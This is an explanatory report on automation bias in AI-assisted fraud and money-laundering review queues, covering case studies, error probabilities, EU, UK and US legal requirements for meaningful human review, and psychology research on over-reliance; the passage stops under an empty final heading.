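# Keeping human judgment independent when AI recommends decisions in fraud, financial crime and compliance review

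## How AI-assisted review queues work and why independence matters

Banks, payment firms and online merchants use software to check transactions for fraud, money laundering and dealings with people under sanctions. The software settles most transactions on its own and passes the uncertain or suspicious ones to people. An alert is a transaction, customer or name match that the software has flagged, and the review queue is the list of alerts waiting for a human decision. The reviewer is the person who makes that decision, such as a fraud analyst, investigator or compliance officer. The decision, called the disposition, may be to close, approve, decline, escalate or report.

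When a reviewer opens a case, an AI output often already points to a disposition. This output, called a recommendation here, may be a risk score, a label, a proposed decision or a drafted case note. Firms keep human reviewers partly because AI systems make mistakes, and a person who reads the evidence can catch some of them. To do this, reviewers need independent judgment, which means basing the decision on their own reading of the evidence. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own assessment, makes this harder.

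### One card payment

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large, unnamed merchant screened online card payments for fraud. A random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, scored each payment's fraud risk from 0 to 1000. In data from autumn 2019, the system automatically approved payments scoring under 500 (82.1% of all payments) and refused those scoring above 617 (3.2%). People decided the payments in between, a range called the review band. The merchant's own rules also sent people some payments from outside the band, equal to 6.2% of transactions in the dataset. Reviewers handled between about 15% and 21% of all payments, depending on whether the two automatic shares already exclude the payments sent by those rules.

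The reviewer sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the location of the buyer's internet address, the type of browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The same screen shows the risk score, as it did in an earlier experiment with this merchant, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021). The reviewer then approves the payment, declines it, or escalates it to a more senior reviewer, who researches further or contacts the customer to ask whether they placed the order. Escalation usually produces the right answer but takes far more time.

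The reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a fraudulent payment that the reviewer approves. The real cardholder disputes the charge and gets the money back, and the merchant loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. If this happens often, word spreads among fraudsters and the processor may impose penalties. A false positive is a legitimate payment that the reviewer declines. The merchant may then lose the sale and perhaps the customer.

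Amarasinghe and colleagues roughly estimated the cost of both errors from purchase data and what the merchant's analysts told them. They priced an approved fraud at three times the value of the order. They priced a declined legitimate order at 0.8 times its value, to account for a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases are worth three times the order. For a $100 order, the two errors cost $300 and $80. Leaving escalation aside, these figures make declining cheaper than approving once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%. At that point, approving and declining both cost about $63 on average (21% of $300 and 79% of $80).

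Whether a case clears that bar depends first on the base rate, the share of cases in the queue that are actually fraudulent or suspicious. At this merchant it was 15%. A reviewer who knew only that an order came from the queue should therefore approve it, and needs evidence of fraud in the order itself before declining. At this base rate, accuracy alone is a poor measure of reviewers, because someone who approved every order in the queue would be right 85% of the time and stop no fraud.

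Feedback on card fraud is plentiful but lopsided. The merchant eventually learns about many of its false negatives, because cardholders dispute charges they did not make. A declined payment creates no charge to dispute, so the merchant learns of a false positive only if the customer complains or successfully tries again.

### One money-laundering alert

Suppose a bank customer deposits $3,000 in cash ten times within 15 days. Each deposit is below the $10,000 above which US banks must file a currency report, but together they total $30,000. Splitting up cash to avoid that report is a common laundering technique called structuring. The deposits could also be the takings from a market stall.

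FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, describes the usual path of such an alert in the United States. FFIEC is the council through which the US banking regulators agree common standards, and BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law. First, monitoring software raises the alert, either by applying fixed rules or by comparing the account with its own history and with similar accounts.

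A reviewer then opens the alert and checks the account records and what the bank knows about the customer, including occupation, line of business and expected activity. The reviewer may then search news and subscription databases. Many alerts have an innocent explanation, such as an inheritance, a gift or the sale of a house. If the reviewer finds one, the alert can be closed at this stage. If not, the reviewer writes up the findings, with a view on whether the bank should file a report, and passes them to a final decision maker. That may be a committee in a large bank, while in a small bank the same employee may do several of these jobs.

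If the decision maker agrees, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The standard is deliberately low. For transactions of $5,000 or more, it is enough that the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money may involve laundering or other illegal activity, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, starting when a review concludes that the activity is suspicious. The software's flag alone does not start this period.

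The bank may not tell the customer about the report. The account may stay open, since law enforcement sometimes asks the bank to keep it open. If the activity continues, the bank reports again. Joint guidance from NCUA (2025), the US regulator of credit unions, gives a timeline with the first report on day 30 and the next on day 150.

An alert that ends without a report can leave less documentation. FFIEC advises banks to document decisions not to file, including the specific reason, but that part of its manual has yet to be updated. According to October 2025 guidance published by NCUA, US law does not require firms to document such decisions.

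### Why the bank rarely learns the truth

A bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) is reporting only a suspicion. It has no duty to confirm that a crime occurred, which is law enforcement's job, and it seldom learns what came of the report. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), an audit for the US Congress, attributed this partly to law enforcement agencies, which usually do not track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN cannot pass that information on to banks.

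Older industry figures show how rarely law enforcement follows up on what banks report. The banks surveyed for the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, roughly one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept records of law enforcement inquiries, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up. Multiplying the two rates gives one or two follow-ups per thousand alerts, but this is a loose estimate because one report can cover several alerts and the 4% comes only from banks that kept records. Whether law enforcement follows up also doesn't prove whether a crime occurred.

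The number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) has grown, and US financial institutions filed 4.7 million in fiscal year 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal. It also reports that 16% to 40% of FBI investigations, depending on the crime, had a link to a SAR or a currency report. These figures are decent evidence that the reports are useful to investigators, but a bank can't use them to work out its error rate, because they measure the share of investigations linked to reports, not the share of SARs that were right.

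Banks learn even less about the alerts they close. If a reviewer closes the file on a real launderer, there is no equivalent of the cardholder who sees a fraudulent charge and complains. The bank therefore doesn't know its miss rate. It doesn't really know its base rate either, because the share of alerts it reports measures only how often it was suspicious. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to focus more on the bank's process than on its individual decisions.

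A bank that wants to measure its miss rate has to establish the correct answers itself. It can use blind second review, in which someone reviews closed cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Or it can add seeded cases, whose answers are already known, to the queue.

### What language-model agents do in the queue

A reviewer who gets only a risk score still has to read the records, but systems built on large language models do some of that reading. An agent built on such a model searches records, pulls out transactions, compares them with the bank's policies and writes up the result.

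*AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that summarise cases, group related alerts and propose the next action. A Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia economist and academic co-authors wrote the article in their own names. It illustrates the gains with a hypothetical regional bank that handles 800 alerts a day, about 90% of them false positives. The assistant proposes to close an alert automatically, ask for more information or escalate. In this example, manual reviews fall by half and the average handling time drops from 15 minutes to 9, while the bank still catches "essentially all previously detected fraud".

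These numbers are only an illustration and should not be used to plan a department. The footnote for the 50% cut cites a software vendor's page about reducing the volume of computer log data, which is a different problem. The condition about previously detected fraud is also weaker than it sounds, because it leaves out fraud that reviewers were already missing. Banks' detailed accounts of their own deployments are hard to find, and much of the public material on results comes from firms that sell the tools.

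*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a research system for reviewing anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts. The system first retrieves a small set of evidence: the rule that raised the alert, the transactions around it, the customer's profile, passages of bank policy and similar past cases. A language model then proposes to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert and drafts a rationale. Each main claim in the rationale must cite an item from the evidence, and the model lists contradicting or missing evidence separately. Finally, the system changes a key fact, for example by removing a link to a high-risk counterparty, and checks whether the proposal and rationale change sensibly.

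On synthetic data, Torres and colleagues report a citation validity of 0.98 but an F1 of only 0.62 for identifying alerts that deserve escalation. F1 combines the share of the system's escalations that were right with the share of alerts worth escalating that it found. If the two shares were equal, each would be 62%, and the system would have missed more than a third of the alerts that needed escalation. A draft note can therefore have nearly perfect citations and still propose the wrong disposition, an error that a reviewer who checks only the citations will miss.

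The bundle also makes reviewers dependent on the retrieval step. If that step leaves out a transaction that would have changed the picture, the model can't take it into account. Neither can a reviewer who reads only the bundle, however carefully, though that reviewer may feel entirely independent.

Richards, a practitioner quoted by Thomson Reuters, expects AI agents to guarantee more suspicious activity reports (SARs), but not necessarily better ones.

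### Independence as a probability

The practical question is how often a suspicious case gets past both the AI and the reviewer. For a truly suspicious alert,

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the AI missed).

In a hypothetical queue of 10,000 alerts, 500 are truly suspicious, and the AI misses 10% of them by recommending that 50 be closed. One reviewer misses 20% of those 50, so 10 get through, or 2% of all the suspicious alerts. An equally skilled reviewer sees the recommendation to close and misses 80% of the 50, so 40 get through, or 8%. The AI is the same in both cases, but the second reviewer has lost independence, because the recommendation made them four times as likely to miss the suspicious alerts that the AI missed.

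Multiplying the AI's overall miss rate by the reviewer's usually underestimates the joint miss rate, because cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. If the first reviewer also misses 18 (4%) of the 450 suspicious alerts that the AI catches, the reviewer's overall miss rate is 28 out of 500, or 5.6%. Multiplying the AI's 10% miss rate by 5.6% predicts about three joint misses, but the example has 10. Some overlap in errors therefore exists even when the recommendation has no influence on the reviewer. To isolate that influence, a firm has to compare reviewers who see the recommendation with reviewers who don't, or who record a decision before it appears (judge-first review).

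The same 18 alerts bring out an objection to independence. They are cases in which the AI was right and the reviewer overrode it, meaning that the reviewer's disposition differed from the recommendation. Rejecting correct recommendations is under-reliance, and accepting wrong ones is over-reliance. A reviewer who mostly follows the AI avoids the first error. Assume, generously, that such a reviewer never overturns a correct escalation:

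| Reviewer | Misses among the 50 the AI would close | Misses among the 450 the AI flags | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the evidence independently | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Mostly follows the AI | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In this example, the independent reviewer lets fewer suspicious alerts through than the reviewer who follows the AI, but only because the AI misses more than 6.25% of them. At that rate, these two reviewers would let the same number through, and with a more accurate AI the follower would let fewer through. A firm with a very accurate model could reasonably question whether independent review is worth paying for.

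Independent review matters partly because the AI's miss rate can change. Jagtiani and colleagues warn that models trained on past patterns make correlated errors when conditions change, and that several models with the same assumptions fail together. Their example is Zillow, a US property company that used linked models to value, bid for and resell houses. The models were all trained on the same data from years of rising prices, and they overestimated prices together when the market slowed in 2021. The company reported losses of $881 million for that year. A reviewer who follows the AI is in effect another model with the same assumptions. When fraudsters find a pattern that the AI does not recognise, the firm's miss rate may rise well above 6.25% before anyone notices, particularly in money laundering, where no complaint reveals the missed cases.

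A reviewer who reads the evidence and reaches the AI's conclusion is still exercising independent judgment, and with a decent model this will happen nearly all the time. Suppose the AI in the invented queue also recommends closing 9,000 of the 9,500 harmless alerts. Of its 9,050 recommendations to close, 9,000 are then correct. If both reviewers rightly close all the harmless alerts, the independent reviewer agrees with 99.6% of the recommendations to close and the follower with 99.9%. A manager who looks only at agreement rates would struggle to tell the two reviewers apart, because they differ on 30 of the 9,050 alerts.

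## What the law requires of the human reviewer

European and British law require a human decision for some outcomes of a review queue, and a reviewer who approves whatever the AI proposes without considering it does not meet this requirement. US banking rules focus on the compliance programme as a whole and largely let the bank decide the individual reviewer's role.

### Decisions about customers under the EU's anti-money-laundering rules

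The most specific duty comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which binds banks and other covered firms directly, without separate national laws. Most of its provisions apply from 10 July 2027, according to the *EU AMLR Compliance Guide*, a summary by the vendor Shufti Pro.

The rule on AI is in Article 76, *Processing of personal data* (2024). Under paragraph 5, firms may take decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, but the systems may only use data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence, the checks on who a customer is and how they use the account. "Meaningful human intervention" is compulsory for any decision to:

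- start a business relationship with a customer, or refuse to start or continue one
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, which is one for a customer who has no lasting relationship with the firm
- increase or decrease the due diligence that the firm applies to a customer

The customer may also ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it. Neither right applies to the EU counterpart of the SAR, the report of suspicion sent to the authorities.

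This list leaves out a lot of ordinary queue work. If a reviewer closes an alert on an existing customer and nothing else changes, the bank has not obviously made any of the listed decisions. The wording ("to enter or refuse to enter into or maintain") is loose enough for a lawyer to argue that the bank has decided to "maintain" the relationship. On the narrower reading, the law requires human involvement in decisions that change how the firm treats a customer, but not in routine closures, including those that let a launderer through. It would then do little about suspicious alerts that both the AI and the reviewer miss.

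Article 76 does not define meaningful intervention, but it gives the purpose of that intervention as "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". To do that, a reviewer needs to see more than a score and a proposed refusal, and needs the power to change the decision. Supervisors and courts will have to settle what else the phrase requires. They will probably look to data protection law, which has dealt with a similar problem for longer.

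### Data protection law and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's preamble includes monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes a law might authorise. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

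Not every fraud decision is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied refused payments above a certain score with no person involved. Article 22 may well not cover a shopper who loses one order, because they can usually buy the item elsewhere. A customer who loses a bank account has a much stronger claim to its protection.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a firm can't avoid Article 22, which covers "solely" automated decisions, by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. For the involvement to count, the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

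The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to disclose how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't made.

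Many payment firms and banks buy fraud scores from outside vendors. If the court's reasoning about credit scores also applies to fraud scores, a vendor's score could be the legally relevant decision even though a reviewer at the bank formally makes it. The court set no percentage at which a firm starts to draw "strongly" on a score. Agreement rates would be a poor way to set one, because even an independent reviewer agrees with a good model nearly all the time. The important question is whether the reviewer would have decided differently if the evidence had pointed the other way.

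The UK has since loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most personal data, firms no longer need to fit one of the three exceptions before they automate a significant decision. They must instead tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

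Under the same Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a token reviewer does not count. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers may specify further what counts as meaningful involvement. A UK firm therefore has less need of a human reviewer to act lawfully, but if it claims to have one, that reviewer's involvement must meet the statutory test.

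### The AI Act and its exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that names automation bias. Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, particularly when the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

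The requirement to be aware of automation bias is modest, because a reviewer may know about the bias and still accept a wrong recommendation. A warning in the training material would therefore be weak evidence that oversight is effective. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for public authorities.

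Most fraud and money-laundering queues seem to fall outside these duties. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception as applying only when fraud detection is the system's main intended use. Under this interpretation, such a system stays outside the category even if its output later feeds into a credit assessment.

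The exception does not cover anti-money-laundering systems, because the Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud for this purpose. These systems are out of scope anyway unless they also assess creditworthiness. Card screening probably needs no exception either, since it scores payments for fraud rather than people's ability to repay a debt.

| What the AI is intended to do | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
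|---|---|---|
| Score card payments for fraud | Probably not | It does not assess creditworthiness |
| Spot forged documents in loan applications | No | The fraud exception applies |
| Assess money-laundering alerts | No | It does not assess creditworthiness |
| Assess money-laundering risk and creditworthiness in one linked system | Possibly | The credit assessment can bring it into scope |
| Score a consumer's ability to repay a loan | Yes | It assesses creditworthiness |
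| Price life or health insurance, with a built-in fraud feature | Yes | The insurance category has no fraud exception |

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. In the Commission's view, classification depends on what the system is for, and the law then requires human oversight if the system is high-risk. The reviewer's role matters to classification only as evidence that the AI does a narrow or preparatory task, or merely improves work that a person has already completed. Even then, a system that profiles people stays high-risk. Splitting one system into several harmless-looking modules doesn't avoid the classification either, because the Commission would assess them together if their combined output materially influences the decision.

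The Commission published these guidelines as a consultation draft on 19 May 2026. According to Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), they use the postponed timetable that EU negotiators had agreed on 7 May, under which the Annex III duties apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products under existing safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. The postponement became law when the amending act entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

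Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to both banks and merchants. A bank's money-laundering reviews will also come under Article 76 of the anti-money-laundering regulation in July 2027, but they may never come under Article 14 of the AI Act.

### The United States

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed what it called a fundamental reform of anti-money-laundering programmes. The existing statute requires a programme to have internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing, but none of these elements requires a person to decide each alert. In 2021, Congress added that people in the United States, within reach of its regulators, must perform the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the programme. That makes people answerable for the programme, but it falls well short of the EU's requirement of human intervention in particular decisions about a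 customer.

FinCEN's proposal encourages banks to use AI. In *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, the law firm Paul Weiss quotes a passage that treats effective use of "artificial intelligence" and other advanced monitoring tools as a way for a bank to show that its programme works. Three banking agencies issued matching proposals in April. The Federal Reserve followed on 7 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Under these proposals, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. One carelessly closed alert would then matter little, but a whole team approving whatever the AI proposes might well count as a systemic failure.

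None of this is in force yet. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) still described the programme rule and its companions as proposals on 30 November 2026, and FinCEN's version would not take effect until 12 months after it issues a final rule.

The banking agencies have revised their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or breaks rules because a quantitative model is wrong or misused. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the new interagency guidance on 17 April in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve published the same text as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance replaces the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement about models in anti-money-laundering systems.

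The new scope covers only part of a modern review queue. A statistical fraud score, such as the merchant's random forest, counts as a model, but fixed monitoring rules with no statistical theory behind them do not. Generative and agentic AI are also out of scope, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank may therefore have guidance for the fraud score but none for the AI-drafted case note shown with it, which may influence the reviewer's decision more.

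Even where the guidance applies, it is not enforceable, and the OCC states that it will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. The OCC discusses testing, validation, monitoring and governance in the bulletin, but does not mention reviewers or how they should treat a model's output. The agencies plan to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. FinCEN (2026) goes further in a fact sheet on its own proposal, sharing the industry's concerns about applying model-risk principles to anti-money-laundering programmes at all.

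### Can people do what these laws ask?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that these policies have two flaws. First, the available research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it. Responsibility also shifts from those who chose the system to the front-line worker who failed to catch its mistake.

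Green was writing about governments, and much of his evidence comes from fields such as criminal justice. But a bank could answer a wrongly rejected customer in the same way.

Green's objection applies more strongly where a firm gains more by adding a reviewer. A firm gains little under the AI Act, because a high-risk system stays high-risk and its developer still has to meet requirements on data quality and accuracy. It gains much more under Article 22 of the GDPR, because real human involvement takes the decision outside the article. Under Article 76 of the anti-money-laundering regulation, a firm can use AI for the listed decisions only if it has a reviewer. Most fraud and money-laundering queues are outside the AI Act's high-risk duties, so they depend on the other two provisions, where Green's objection is strongest.

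One reply to Green is that oversight can be designed better. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux separates people whose decision is a necessary part of the process from people who correct a decision already made. He proposes building distrust of the overseers into the institution, so that someone checks their work too. His proposal is reasonable in principle, but in making it he concedes a good part of Green's point, that appointing an overseer is not enough.

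Another reply is that reviewers do more than catch errors. Suppose a bank decides to drop the customer who made ten cash deposits of $3,000, and the customer brings in the accounts of a market stall. Someone has to listen, understand the new evidence and be able to reverse the decision. That is valuable even if people are mediocre at spotting the AI's mistakes unprompted. But this supports having a person hear challenges more strongly than having a person review every alert. Hearing challenges also won't catch launderers whom the bank wrongly cleared, since they won't complain.

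Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm with human oversight, it should produce evidence that the oversight works, and the public should have a say. This public role has no obvious equivalent in a private bank, but a bank could also be asked for evidence that its oversight works.

### What a firm could show a supervisor

None of these laws includes a complete checklist, but the 2018 data protection guidelines are a good place to start. They advise firms to record how much human involvement a decision has and at what stage. They also call for a reviewer who has authority and competence and considers the relevant data, so firms could keep evidence of each on file.

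The reviewer's authority should be visible in the workflow. If a reviewer can accept a proposed refusal with one click but needs a manager's approval to keep the customer, the firm will struggle to argue that the reviewer was free to do either. A training certificate is not enough to show competence, so a firm could add the reviewer's results from practice cases that include wrong recommendations.

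To show that the reviewer considered the evidence, the firm can log which records they opened, when the recommendation appeared and when they decided, but a log doesn't prove that they read the records. A written reason helps if it refers to facts in the case. The firm should keep the reviewer's own words separate from text that the AI drafted, because otherwise the note may not show the reviewer's own reasoning. The firm should also record the reviewer's workload. FinCEN penalised U.S. Bank in 2018 after the bank had limited its alerts to suit its staffing.

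The Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) suggests tracing selected transactions through the whole process to check whether the data entered the system, the intended rule operated, someone reviewed the alert, and the relevant findings reached the decision maker. For AI-assisted review, the trace could usefully also check whether the reviewer had access to evidence that the AI left out. A firm may have to answer such questions years later. When FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026, the resolution also required the firm to re-examine past transactions. A file containing only the AI's score and a record of the reviewer's click would be of little use in such a re-examination.

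All this shows only that reviewers could have exercised independent judgment. To show that they actually do, a firm needs cases in which it knows the AI's recommendation was wrong, so an override rate alone is weak evidence. For refusals under Article 76, the firm could take a set of legitimate customers whom the AI proposed to reject and report how many the reviewers kept.

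## How a recommendation changes a reviewer's decision

A reviewer may have the authority, training and records needed to reject a wrong recommendation and still accept it. Psychologists and economists have studied several causes, mostly in experiments with recruiters, members of the public and people doing visual-search tasks. The few experiments with professional fraud reviewers mainly tested what the screen should show. The findings are therefore a better guide to the direction of each effect than to how large it would be in a bank.

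### Errors of commission and omission

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, as when a reviewer closes the alert on a real launderer because the AI proposed closing it. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning. For example, the AI's case note might cover ten cash deposits but leave out a transfer abroad the next day, and the reviewer doesn't check for transfers.

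Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, tested how often people follow wrong advice. They asked 295 members of the public to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, said to come from either an AI or other people, that was right half the time. The reported averages imply that participants followed about three-quarters of the correct guidance and a little over 40% of the incorrect guidance. In an earlier study without guidance, people misjudged just under 30% of such faces. Wrong guidance therefore seems to have added errors, although the two studies had different participants.

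When asked to tell real faces from fake ones, participants followed human guidance about as often as AI guidance, so a colleague's opinion on a case file could also mislead a reviewer. Attitudes were linked to performance only among people who received AI guidance, where those who viewed AI more favourably did worse at the task.

Romeo and Conti summarise earlier reviews that found more automation bias when people were overloaded and when the output was hard to verify. A reviewer can compare the birth dates in a possible sanctions match within seconds, but may need an hour to work out whether a shop's cash deposits fit its trade. A wrong recommendation is therefore more likely to go unnoticed in the cash deposit case.

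### The first answer on the screen

Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees influences their later judgment. It can affect even reviewers who distrust the AI and read the evidence, because the AI's suggestion influences what they look for and how they interpret what they find. Suppose two reviewers receive the same alert about ten deposits of $3,000. One sees "probable structuring" and searches for linked accounts, while the other sees "consistent with a cash business" and searches for proof of a market stall. Both may find some support for the suggestion they saw and will feel that they investigated properly.

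The closest evidence from professionals comes from fingerprint examiners, who compare a print with a computer-ranked list of possible matches. According to research cited by Pearson and colleagues, examiners wrongly declare more matches near the top of the list and miss more true matches further down. Sanctions reviewers face a similar task when software ranks sanctioned people whose names resemble a customer's.

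However, the fingerprint findings don't establish anchoring as the cause. The best candidate is usually near the top of the list, so examiners may have learned to trust the ranking. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to show the same recommendation to some people before they read the evidence and to others afterwards.

### Less checking when the AI seems accurate

Checking takes effort, and a good AI makes that effort look wasted. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, puts this into a simple model. A correct decision is worth 1 to the person making it, and checking costs C but guarantees the right answer. After seeing the AI's output, the person believes there is a probability p that the answer is yes. Checking is worthwhile only if

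C < p < 1 − C.

If C is 0.05 and a mediocre AI leaves a 10% chance that an alert is suspicious, the reviewer checks it and gets it right. If a better AI lowers that chance to 3%, the reviewer closes the alert unread and is wrong 3% of the time, so the better AI makes the final decision worse. The model optimistically assumes that checking never fails, but the conflict is real because the reviewer does the work of checking, while the bank bears most of the loss from a missed launderer.

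To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select candidates for their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Recruiters received their hourly wage plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly gave them no AI, an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or one that was always right. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period:

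| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters followed the AI that was 85% accurate more often than the one that was 75% accurate, and spent about 11 seconds less on each application. But recruiters using the more accurate AI spent roughly as long as those with no AI. The experiment therefore found that a weaker AI made people work harder, but it didn't show that a better one made them work less than they would have alone.

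The paper is best known for its claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions, but the evidence for this is too thin to be a good reason for a bank to buy a worse model. Chance could easily explain the one-point difference in accuracy (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted the recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI's advantage was of borderline significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one performed "well" and made "some". He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

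People working through a review queue have plenty of reason to check less, because they rarely find errors. In the invented queue, only 50 of the 9,050 alerts that the AI recommends closing are suspicious. A reviewer who carefully checks 100 of these recommendations will more likely than not find no errors.

### When suspicious cases are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled x-rayed luggage. When the share of pictures containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

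When targets are rare, people could miss more of them either because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects or because they demand stronger evidence before answering "present". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found the second pattern. Rarity moved people's threshold for answering "present" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but did not reliably change their ability to tell targets from harmless objects. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects when targets are rare. In a review queue, the equivalent would be opening fewer records.

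Some of this shift is sensible. A person who wants to make as few errors as possible should require evidence that favours "suspicious" by at least

(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate.

At a base rate of 50%, this ratio is 1 to 1, and at the invented queue's 5% it is 19 to 1. Among the alerts that the AI recommends closing, it is 180 to 1, because the AI's sorting has made suspicious cases nine times rarer there than in the whole queue. This is the group where the reviewer is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. A bank would want a much lower threshold, since missing a launderer is worse than taking another look.

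Reviewers may be more likely to miss types of crime they rarely see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a phone game about baggage screening spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is good at recognising structuring could similarly miss a laundering method that turns up twice a year.

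Reviewing alerts is partly like searching a picture, but it also involves deciding what counts as suspicious. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which the rare-target effect reversed. When a category became rare and people got no feedback, they widened it to include cases they would previously have left out. In visual search, feedback after every trial made the rare-target effect larger.

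These differences make it hard to predict what happens in each queue. Money-laundering reviewers see few real cases and get almost no feedback, so they may miss launderers or start to see structuring in innocent deposits. Card-fraud reviewers get more feedback, but the merchant's 15% base rate was well above the 2% to 5% typical of the search experiments. A long run of recommendations to close cases might act like feedback and lead reviewers to think that nearly everything is harmless, but this is speculation.

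### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

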